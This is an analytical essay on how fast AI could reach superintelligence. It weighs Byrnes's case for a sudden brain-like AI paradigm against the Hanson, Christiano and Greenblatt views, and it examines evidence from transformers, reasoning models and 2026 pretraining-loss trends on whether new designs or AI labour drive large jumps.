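### From language models to brain-like AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or scaffolding developers add. He doesn't argue for this at length, but his main reason is that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them strong abilities quickly but no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. For example, he says they can't found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

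Byrnes then argues that a much better way of learning must exist, because the brain uses one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as more or less a single learning method that starts with no knowledge. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and humans have had little time to evolve since they split from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

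In the comments, he uses running a restaurant as an example of what he thinks this core would change. To get a language model to do the job, a developer might collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated one for the model to practise in. No human owner learns the job that way, and the data may not exist. He thinks a brain-like AI would start work and figure it out. Greenblatt replied that the difference hardly matters if AI can do the extra development quickly and cheaply.

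Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics chip could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run. It would cost about $13,000, based on another commenter's estimate that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. His guess depends on opinions about what the brain computes that many researchers don't share.

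Byrnes's most important claim about the speed of takeoff is that little research would remain once the new AI was doing impressive things that language models couldn't. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years, whereas he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as requiring millions. He compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far past that level took little more. Similarly, a brain-like AI couldn't copy human understanding and would have to develop it on its own. Byrnes thinks whatever got it that far would also take it further, especially as developers could enlarge it, speed it up and run many copies.

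### How much would self-improvement add?

Bostrom called the difficulty of improving a system its recalcitrance. In the usual argument for a software takeoff, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI supplies so much research effort that progress speeds up anyway. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low for the new paradigm, so he thinks a small human team could make rapid progress with no increase in effort.

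His estimates show how large the difference is. If 30 person-years of work remain, 30 researchers can finish in a year, but if a million remain, a thousand researchers would need a thousand years. In that case, a fast takeoff is impossible unless AI does most of the work.

Byrnes accepts that the new AI would eventually help to improve itself. If it doubled the team's speed for what would have been the last four months of that year, the work would take ten months instead of twelve, a minor gain in a takeoff that was already fast.

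Byrnes disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who put much more weight on AI becoming better than people at AI research. Byrnes thinks an AI would get that good only through a learning ability that also worked in every other field. By then it would already have made the controversial leap, and further self-improvement would hardly matter.

If Byrnes is right, today's measurements would give little warning. Time horizons and staff surveys track language models, while the new AI would be an obscure research project until shortly before it became superintelligent. He doubts that its developers would even have started using it for their own work by then. In 2025 he guessed that superintelligence was probably 5 to 25 years away, without much confidence in either number.

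### What Byrnes thought in 2026

Byrnes still held this view in an early 2026 interview, though he had stopped saying that language models would "plateau". He said they might keep improving, as chess programs do, and still never match people in certain ways. He admitted that if someone had made him guess, he would probably have underestimated how capable the models had become.

The weakness Byrnes stressed was that language models cannot build up new knowledge over long periods. He imagined sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years with no new training data. People invented language, science and a global economy without any outside data, but Byrnes doubted that language models could do the same. Most of what they know is in their weights, while a new discovery exists only in the limited text that a model can consult at one time. In his view, retraining the weights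 on the model's own conclusions would eventually fail too, because the model would also learn its mistakes, which would lead to more mistakes.

Byrnes doubts that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks solves this problem, because he thinks it adds little to what a model learns in pretraining. He cited a study in which models trained this way usually gave first-try answers that the original model would have found within a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He cautioned that research outside the leading companies might not reflect their latest methods.

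Later results count against part of this. Byrnes said language models were much better at imitating what people do over minutes, or perhaps hours, than over days and weeks. By November 2026, METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours of skilled human work. AI has also helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Those proofs don't refute his main claim, because he had already allowed that a language model might come up with an important new mathematical concept, but doubted that it could spend months building on it without people.

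His worry about accumulating mistakes applies least to mathematics, where proof checkers catch the errors. In other fields, agents could run experiments and ask people to review their conclusions, and the company could train the next model only on work that passed these checks. No one knows yet whether that would be enough for open-ended fields.

### Few insights or a lot of content?

The disagreement goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson returned to the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, video calls and hypertext in 1968. If a few key insights were enough for a takeoff, Engelbart's team was well placed to achieve one, but its tools didn't make it radically productive, and it lost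 most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even traveling to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson applied the same reasoning to minds. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after a live debate in 2011, he predicted that superintelligent systems would get their abilities mainly from vast mental content and computing power, and only a little from their architecture. He therefore thought one small team was unlikely to find a design that took it from obscurity to world domination within weeks. Notes from a later conversation with Hanson, published by the research group AI Impacts, describe intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general.

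Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison and the arrival of human brains was a better one. The human brain was a new design that gave humans an enormous advantage over every other species, although most of its parts already existed in other apes.

Language models offer some support for both sides. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom* thought Yudkowsky was right that developers mostly train new systems from scratch instead of reusing old ones. The commenter thought Hanson was right about the importance of human content, because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating people. The transformer is also a fairly simple design that does little until developers train it on a vast amount of text.

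Byrnes could accept that Hanson was right about language models and still expect Yudkowsky to be right about the next paradigm. A brain-like AI would also need a lot of content, but it would gather it by itself. Byrnes expects this to take a couple of weeks of training on a few powerful chips, whereas people need decades. If it weren't that fast, the takeoff he expects would be much slower, even if the AI's design were simple.

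### What the human example can establish

In a later debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over human evolution. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Evolution had selected human ancestors for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brain could also design a nuclear plant. Since natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes, he concluded that a modest change in design must be able to produce abilities in many fields at once.

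Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already answered this argument in a 2018 essay that Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could easily have missed simple changes that would have made them far better at both. It also can't plan for later generations, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge that benefits the whole group. AI developers want useful systems at every stage. If general intelligence is useful, they will try to get it early, even in a weak or expensive form, and AI systems should then become more useful fairly smoothly.

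Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution selected for, the human example is still evidence about possible designs, because a small change did produce a large gain. He granted that the first general AI might well be weaker than a person, but he saw no reason it should take years to become powerful after its developers gave it a hundred times more compute.

Both arguments can be right. Human evolution is good evidence that a small change in design can bring a large gain in ability. It is much weaker evidence that AI developers will find such a change suddenly, because, unlike evolution, they are looking for one.

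Ngo doubted that developers would avoid oversights like evolution's, and gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. AI researchers, for example, neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised them. Companies may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, in which case they would be aiming less directly than Christiano assumed. If an insight works better with more compute, finding it late produces a larger jump than finding it early.

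Ngo also considered whether culture might have been of little use to animals until they had other skills. One line of research suggests that culture's value rises steeply as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in accuracy can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates, even if selection has favoured culture all along.

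However, AI differs from animals in a way that supports Christiano, because people can make up for what an AI lacks, while an animal has to do everything needed to survive. An AI with uneven abilities can therefore be useful long before it is general, which gives developers a reason to build and improve intermediate versions.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap came when people began to accumulate knowledge across generations, and that AI development has no comparable gain to come because new models already learn from the written record. New models don't reuse the compute that went into earlier ones, but reusing it would add little. If each model gets five times as much compute as the last, all the earlier models together used a quarter as much as the newest, so reusing all of that compute would be like making the newest training run 25% larger.

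This weakens the comparison with human evolution, but it doesn't rule out a better way of learning. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His slow takeoff is still fairly fast, since it requires only that the world economy double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

### Why hasn't anyone found it yet?

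A much better paradigm could have made companies a fortune, so if one existed, perhaps someone would have found it already. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large potential profits, but he notes that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases and that nobody created Bitcoin until long after it became possible. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize.

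The example shows that an idea can stay hidden for more than a century while brilliant people search for it. But AI helped find the proof in November 2026, so it might also help find the new paradigm.

Another commenter argued that several alternatives to the transformer had matched its performance without substantially beating it, which suggested that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the alternatives might all share a limit. They are different architectures trained in much the same way, so their similar results are weak evidence about a system that learns differently.

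### Would weaker versions come first?

The most detailed criticism is a comment by Greenblatt on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to get an inefficient version of any new paradigm working first, probably on a huge number of chips. They might combine it with language models, so its gains would blend into existing trends. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

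Greenblatt also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. He estimates that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more compute to improve from 2 standard deviations above the median (a skilled player) to 7.5 (far beyond the best human). For AI in general, he expected each tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of top experts. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more compute.

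How long this takes depends on how efficient the first working version is. If it needs only the 2 × 10²² operations that Byrnes suggests, a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ can immediately give it 5,000 times more compute. That would be more than enough for a climb like the one in Go, but not for the slower one. If the first version needs 10²⁶ operations, even a thirtyfold increase would take about two years at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, unless better algorithms sped it up.

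Evolution gives a further reason to expect weaker versions. It works in small steps, and each step generally has to be useful by itself. One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on some 20 innovations, each hard to discover, and that an AI with only a few of them would be useful but limited. Another replied that engineers could still see a sudden jump. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but someone copying a modern one part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in place.

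Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. His claim covers only the period after it begins to do impressive things that language models can't, and he thinks its developers will be nearly finished by then. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, because a model trained by imitation learns to repeat a puzzling remark, whereas a person would ask what it means. Greenblatt thinks developers would find some way to use human data because doing so would bring results sooner.

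Byrnes's claim gets easier to satisfy as language models improve, because a new kind of AI has to be more capable before it can do anything they can't, and is then closer to superintelligence. But by then language models would already be doing much of the AI research, so a small team of people would be less likely to develop the new AI without AI's help.

In 2025 Greenblatt gave only a 3% chance to a strict version of the scenario. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 leading chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group builds powerful AI. Byrnes's forecast allows up to two years, so the 3% doesn't cover his whole view. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough would bring a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before AI could fully automate AI research. He gave about a 20% chance of such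 a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence, so about half of that probability falls after AI can do so.

### What if AI finds the new design?

The two explanations for a rapid takeoff are compatible. Language models might speed up AI research and discover a brain-like design that overtakes them. Byrnes doubts this. He expects language models to help as good software libraries and search engines do, without becoming independent researchers. He adds that it hardly matters to him who makes the discovery, because he is mainly concerned with the dangers that follow.

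Whether existing AI helps find the new design matters a great deal for the order of events. Suppose people alone would need 15 years to find the design, the middle of Byrnes's range, and another year to develop it into superintelligence. If AI made the search three times as fast, the whole process would take six years instead of 16. Self-improvement would have saved ten years, all before the new AI existed. Progress in the final year would still be fast because of the design.

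A new kind of AI would be easier to find if it took little compute to train. If a full training run needs only 2 × 10²² operations, a company could test 5,000 designs with the compute of one 10²⁶-operation run. The shortage of chips for large experiments, which may limit other AI research, would then hardly slow the search.

Recognising a promising design could be much harder. Byrnes compares language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. Inventing a heat shield is progress towards a rocket, but it doesn't make an aeroplane fly better. An agent that kept only changes that improved current models would discard an invention like that. People could give agents a better target, such as how much a small system learns from very little data. But somebody has to choose that target, and AI is still weak at deciding what is worth pursuing, which is one of the skills research requires.

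| How the takeoff happens | Role of self-improvement | Likely order |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep improving language models | AI does most of the research | Automated AI research, then expert parity, perhaps years later |
| People discover a brain-like design | Shortens the last few months | Both at almost the same time |
| Developers gradually blend a new design into language models | AI helps throughout | Automated AI research first, with a gap that depends on how quickly the blend improves |
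| AI with uneven abilities discovers a brain-like design | Brings the discovery forward | Strong AI research first, then expert parity soon after the discovery |

In the last case, self-improvement would bring very large gains before AI matched top experts at everything. The language models that made the discovery would need to be good at AI research, but they could still be poor at medicine or negotiation. If discovering the design requires abilities that language models lack, people will have to find it, and events will follow the order Byrnes expects.

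A brain-like AI could also need less time to gather real-world evidence. A cardiologist becomes an expert after years of reading and instruction and a few thousand patients. An AI that learned as efficiently could read the same books in days, and copies of it working in many hospitals could see as many patients within weeks. If existing records showed well enough how such patients fare, the AI might match the best cardiologists within months.

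## Do past advances show that new designs, or AI labour, cause the large jumps?

Nobody has yet seen a takeoff of either kind, but AI has made several large jumps since 2012. If new designs cause these jumps, researchers should be able to trace each one to a particular change. If AI labour causes them, many small gains should arrive faster and faster as AI does more of the research.

| What to look at | If a new design is the cause | If AI labour is the cause |
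|---|---|---|
| Shape of progress | A sudden step, or a lasting change of slope | A pace that rises gradually |
| Effect of undoing one change | Most of the gain disappears | Very little happens |
| Timing | Follows a discovery | Follows growth in AI's help with research |
| Other companies | Catch up once they copy the change | Stay behind if their AI is weaker |

More compute or more people can produce the same patterns. A much larger training run brings a sudden step, and a company that doubles its research staff gets small gains more often. AI labour could also discover a new design, and the resulting step would then come from self-improvement.

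### What the transformer contributed

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of past models and estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8 times as efficient each year. The estimate combines all the changes, so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which ones mattered.

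Researchers started with a small transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, then measured how much extra compute the model needed to perform as well as before. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the switch from the previous type of network, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Combining the separate results of small improvements found by AI agents could overestimate the total gain in the same way.

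The transformer's predecessor was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's models. By contrast, reversing four later refinements to the transformer barely changed how it improved with scale.

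They then extrapolated to the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The gains multiply, so the last column gives each gain's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

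The second row is a change in how developers divide compute, not a new design. Advice from 2020 led them to put too much of any extra compute into bigger models and too little into more training text. In 2022, researchers who compared many training runs found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. AI agents could plausibly do that kind of work, since each run produces a clear score.

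The total is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better data or many untested refinements could explain the difference, or the earlier estimate could be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that it may be about ten times too high, because models grew larger and more efficient at the same time and the two effects are hard to separate.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain is more robust, because it held when the estimated difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's slopes changed by 25%.

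So the largest known gain in efficiency came from a new design, which people discovered. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this 352-fold gain equals about two and a half years of progress. But the gain built up over several years as companies trained larger models, so overall progress could look smooth even though one change caused much of it.

### What a company could gain with fixed compute

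If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs would have stopped growing too. To show how easily this dependence on compute can mislead a forecaster, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all have the same design. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. The first comparison suggests rapid software progress even though nobody in the example has discovered anything new.

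At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount of compute, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the period. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give a 32-fold increase over ten years. This weakens the case for a software takeoff that relies on repeating the past rate of algorithmic progress without adding chips.

However, a leading company with a fixed supply of chips would still have far more than 10¹⁶ operations available. If its researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the company could get most of the benefit as soon as it trained a full-sized model. A company with fixed compute could therefore still make a large gain from a new discovery, even though it would not get years of further gains from an old one.

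A test on one small model could miss such a design. Testing each idea at several sizes would help, because a steeper improvement can show up long before the advantage is large, as it did in the LSTM experiments. But the mistaken advice of 2020 also came from extrapolating small experiments, so this method isn't reliable either.

### Can small improvements add up to a large jump?

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a good record of progress made without a new type of network. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in 82 steps. Training became 33 times as fast, though each step increased the speed by only about 4.4% on average.

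A jump caused by AI labour would look like this, although people did most of the work here. Two leading contributors estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Agents that could test ideas cheaply would save much of that time. When METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a version from March 2026, the two best made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

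The contest probably makes small gains look more powerful than they would be at an AI company. It measures elapsed time, so code that suits one particular chip counts as much as a better learning method. Contestants also have only one small model to improve.

### Reasoning models

The reasoning models of late 2024 brought a large jump without a new architecture. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were still transformers, but reinforcement learning had taught them to work through a problem at length before answering. Figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026 help separate this change from better pretraining. The table gives those reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text, so lower is better. The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

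| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with a base model that was no better, while GPT-4.5, which had a much better base model, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. If each doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, o1's gain is equivalent to about an 11-fold improvement in efficiency. This agrees well with a separate estimate, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that the shift to reasoning was equivalent to ten times as much pretraining compute.

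AI progress in general also sped up around this time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. April 2024 is some months before o1, so unless that estimated date is wrong, reasoning can't explain the whole acceleration. Better post-training may have started it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but according to Kaplan's figures they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

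Several changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lists more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and the written chain of reasoning. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of ability. It stayed steady on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work.

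Rapid growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning could also explain the jumps. Companies had used little compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than pretraining compute until the two were about equal. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this may have caused a temporary acceleration, which would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year if the acceleration soon stopped. Time horizons have since kept doubling about every four months, so the acceleration has lasted longer than a brief catch-up would, though a different cause may have taken over in 2026.

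*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that the acceleration of 2024 was partly an illusion. People choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons could share the same distortion, which is a good reason not to count them as independent confirmations. But a shared distortion doesn't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o1, because o1 made the same jump from nearly the same base.

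AI labour is unlikely to have caused the 2024 acceleration, because AI gave researchers little help at the time. Reasoning models are evidence that people can cause a large jump by changing how they train an existing design. This partly supports Byrnes, who expects a new way of learning to cause a rapid takeoff, but the change was much smaller than the one he has in mind, and companies added it to language models gradually.

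### Why did pretraining suddenly improve in 2026?

Developers calculate pretraining loss by giving a model text it hasn't trained on. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

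OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of the company's base models on its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76 in 2026, its models began to produce major results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown.

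The slow period makes the ratio look more dramatic. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older, and steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. Almost all of the earlier fall in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had reached 0.876 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but went back to cheaper base models because reasoning gave better results for the money.

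*Where have the really big AI models gone*, published in the newsletter Transformer in October 2025, described this as a pause in the growth of pretraining. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in OpenAI's old pattern, would have occupied at least 200,000 chips and perhaps far more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them for customers and experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the old trend. Some of the rapid fall in 2026 may therefore come from growth that OpenAI had postponed.

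It was still a large improvement. No model can predict text perfectly, and the lowest possible loss is unknown. If the loss above that minimum follows a power law in effective compute, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 2.1 times as many doublings of effective compute as reducing it from 0.99 to 0.91 with a minimum of zero, and about 2.9 times as many with a minimum of 0.6.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and says automation played a smaller part. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. But it gives no separate figures for research and compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

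The timing supports OpenAI's view that AI labour didn't start the acceleration. The loss began falling early in the year, when the typical OpenAI researcher used hardly any paid AI. By October, median use had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's research update. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labour and compute, those answers imply that agents made research only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The likely range for AI's effect on research is 1.3 to 2.5 times, and even the top of that range would not let AI alone account for a sevenfold change.

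Part of the curve could also be an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress before 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz considers this possible but doubtful, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's curve also shows a sharp fall, for an unreleased model from November, which makes an artefact less likely.

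### Anthropic's faster progress

The evidence for AI labour is better at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the doubling of the company's pace to AI, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations each.

The shape of the curve is also closer to what we would expect from AI labour, because the pace stays high across several models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the faster trend, which doesn't fit a single jump from one new design or one larger model. The public models alone could suggest such a jump, because a reader could see one step at Claude Mythos and no change of pace before or after it.

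However, progress on Epoch AI's index also became 1.9 times as fast in 2024, the same as METR's figure for Anthropic, and AI labour can hardly have been responsible. A doubling of the pace therefore isn't distinctive evidence of self-improvement. People at Anthropic could have found a better training method in late 2025, just as others had a year earlier.

METR also had evidence that Anthropic kept private. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted with research and made few fully autonomous contributions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Credit for such work is hard to divide. If a researcher has an idea and agents test 50 versions of it in a week, the gain may be due to both.

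OpenAI's account and METR's can both be true. OpenAI described its base models' loss, while METR measured Anthropic's finished models, which also benefit from post-training. Agents may help more with post-training, where experiments are smaller and scores come sooner.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

A company could separate compute from better methods by training four models. The losses below are invented.

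| | Old amount of compute | New amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| New methods | 0.84 | 0.76 |

More compute alone lowers the loss by 0.04 and better methods alone lower it by 0.06, but together they lower it by 0.14. The extra 0.04 appears only when the company has both, so a company with fixed compute would lose it. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with the transformer. Full-sized runs would be expensive, but a series of smaller ones would show whether the new methods save the same percentage of compute at every scale.

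The company could then remove the new methods one at a time. If removing a single change returned the loss most of the way to its earlier level, that change would be the main cause of the gain. If the company had to remove dozens of changes to get the same effect, the gain came from many small improvements. Records of who proposed each change, and how many experiments agents ran to make it work, would help show how much AI labour contributed. They couldn't show how long people would have needed to find the same changes. To learn that, the company would have to give some research teams much less AI than others and compare their progress.

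Comparisons between companies would be cheaper. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. One result can't show how fast Microsoft is improving. If several companies published such figures regularly, we could see whether those with the best AI were improving faster than the rest or everyone sped up when new chips arrived.

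Evidence from before 2025 suggests that the large jumps came mainly from new designs and training methods that people discovered, with growing compute multiplying their effect. This doesn't show that AI labour is weak, because so little of it was used. Anthropic's progress since October 2025 is the first good candidate for an acceleration caused mainly by AI, but the published evidence is also consistent with people having found a better method. OpenAI thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If the 2026 acceleration came mostly from postponed growth in compute, it should fade once the larger training runs are finished, but if AI labour is becoming the main cause, the pace should keep rising even at companies whose compute grows no faster than before.
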